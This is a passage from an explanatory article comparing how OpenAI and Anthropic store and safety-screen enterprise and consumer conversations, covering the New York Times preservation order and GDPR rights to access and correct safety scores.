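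Both designs also make it harder for the AI company to learn from its errors. According to Forrester, one of Anthropic's reasons for storing data in June was to reduce false positives. If only customers can read flagged conversations, OpenAI and Anthropic can estimate precision only from what customers choose to report. Customers have more reason to report a false alarm that led to them losing access than one they closed in a minute. Recall would be even harder to estimate, because nobody has much reason to search a bank's unflagged conversations for misuse that the system missed.

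### Where the two systems stood in late November

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. It has published one, and its developer documentation refers readers to the paper's Appendix A for details. The documentation now lists three arrangements for customers with special retention terms:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores | Can its staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or responses; the customer must set up its own storage | No |
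| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content in encrypted logs on servers that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers mark as a possible violation | Yes |

OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, and apply one of the other two arrangements instead. It can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's August promise therefore has an exception that allows something like the human review that made Anthropic's June rule unpopular. OpenAI would use it for selected customers, whereas Anthropic applied its rule to everyone who used the models.

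Anthropic's rollout seems to have gone more slowly. Its *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Claude Fable 5.2 from November 9, still says Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". Customers can apply through a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing it does not guarantee access.

In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this arrangement, including in response to misuse. The arrangement is slightly awkward because the company argued in June that it could not detect sophisticated attacks on these models without storing data. Real-time classifiers still check the traffic, but only as requests arrive, and that limitation led to the 30-day rule. Anthropic may have decided that the customers it approved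 were unlikely attackers.

Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by late August, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. An auditor could test the most important claim fairly directly by planting marked secrets in a customer's conversations, as Mehta did with canaries, and checking whether any reached the AI company.

### What consumers do not get

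None of this applies to personal accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Private Safety Processing doesn't change that. Anthropic's safeguards are also for businesses. A consumer can't hold the encryption keys, keep the company's staff from reading a flagged chat, or receive the alert. Locking a chat in ChatGPT only hides it from people who use the same phone or computer.

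This gets things somewhat backwards, since personal accounts hold most of the chats about suicide, illness and marriage.

Part of the difference is easy to defend, because a bank has a security team that can review an alert about an employee, while a consumer would be reviewing an alert about themselves. Someone planning a shooting would dismiss it. That is a good reason not to let consumers dismiss alerts, but it doesn't explain why they can't find out about one after a reviewer has closed the case. It also doesn't rule out giving them a log of when the AI company's employees opened their chats, which Anthropic already offers to eligible organisations.

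### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override any of these schedules. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The newspaper wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, and argued that users who had got around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including temporary chats and conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who were not involved in the lawsuit, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

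The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise or Edu plans. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

The two sides later agreed to end the preservation order, and Wang approved the agreement on October 9, 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats had ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, and the company went back to its usual deletion schedule. But it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the Times identified. So someone who deleted a chat about morphine in July 2025 could not count on the 30-day limit, even after the order ended.

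The case also showed that a court can make OpenAI hand over stored chats. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that the company give the newspapers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. The sample mattered for its text, since a title or safety score would hardly show whether ChatGPT had copied an article.

The order strengthened the case for storing nothing for business customers. Both new systems partly give up the advantage of storing nothing, because the conversations are kept somewhere for automated checks to read. A court could order the customer to produce them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed by late August whether a court could obtain them in a lawsuit against the AI company.

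### Seeing and correcting a label under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not that person supplied it. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled in his favour, holding that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data.

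Safety scores, safety summaries and age estimates almost certainly count as personal data when they are linked to an account, a bit like an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. Clio's published clusters don't, as long as nobody can trace them to a person. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists monitoring content and estimating age among its uses of personal data, so a user could ask specifically for the labels these produce. The company normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex.

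An "export my data" button can return less than a formal access request. The GDPR gives people a separate right to take their data to another service, which covers only data they provided. European regulators interpret this as including a user's activity but not what a company infers from it, so an export can leave out every safety score and still satisfy that rule. A user who finds no labels in an export can't conclude that none exist, and would need to make a formal access request for them.

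OpenAI or Anthropic could resist part of such a request. The right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, and national laws can limit it to protect criminal investigations. A company could also argue that people who see their scores will learn how to stay just under the threshold. This is a serious objection to releasing a detailed history of scores in real time, but a much weaker one to releasing a single flag from last year that a reviewer dismissed.

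People can demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data, but this right is harder to apply than the right of access because it isn't obvious what makes a score inaccurate. In Nowak's case, the court said a candidate can't use the right to fix wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what the candidate wrote. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if it failed to record what the examiner thought. By the same reasoning, a company might argue that "self-harm: 0.81" is an accurate record of the classifier's output, even if the user was only worried about their father.

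The user can fairly reply that accuracy depends on what the data is used for. If the company uses the score as evidence that the user is at risk, and the user isn't, the score is misleading. The GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed, for example by adding their own statement, and restrict the data's use while the organisation checks a disputed fact. A written note that "the user wants to die" would be easier to challenge than a number, because it makes a claim that can be false.

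Stronger rights apply when a computer makes an important decision by itself. In 2023 the same court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled, in the case of an Austrian woman refused a contract by a phone company, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests. A user banned because of a classifier's score could rely on both rulings, but would first have to show that losing a chatbot account affects them as seriously as being refused credit. Someone who keeps months of work in the account could at least argue this.

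Employees generally have to ask their employer first, because the employer usually decides how the company's data is used. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would make this simpler, since the employer would hold both the conversation and the flag. But employees would then have to ask their employer for a copy of a flag against them that the employer may not have told them about.

There appears to be no public case of a ChatGPT or Claude user obtaining their safety scores through an access request. Anyone in Europe with an account could make such a request. For a flagged Claude chat, it would be best to ask within two years, while Anthropic may still have the conversation as well as the score.
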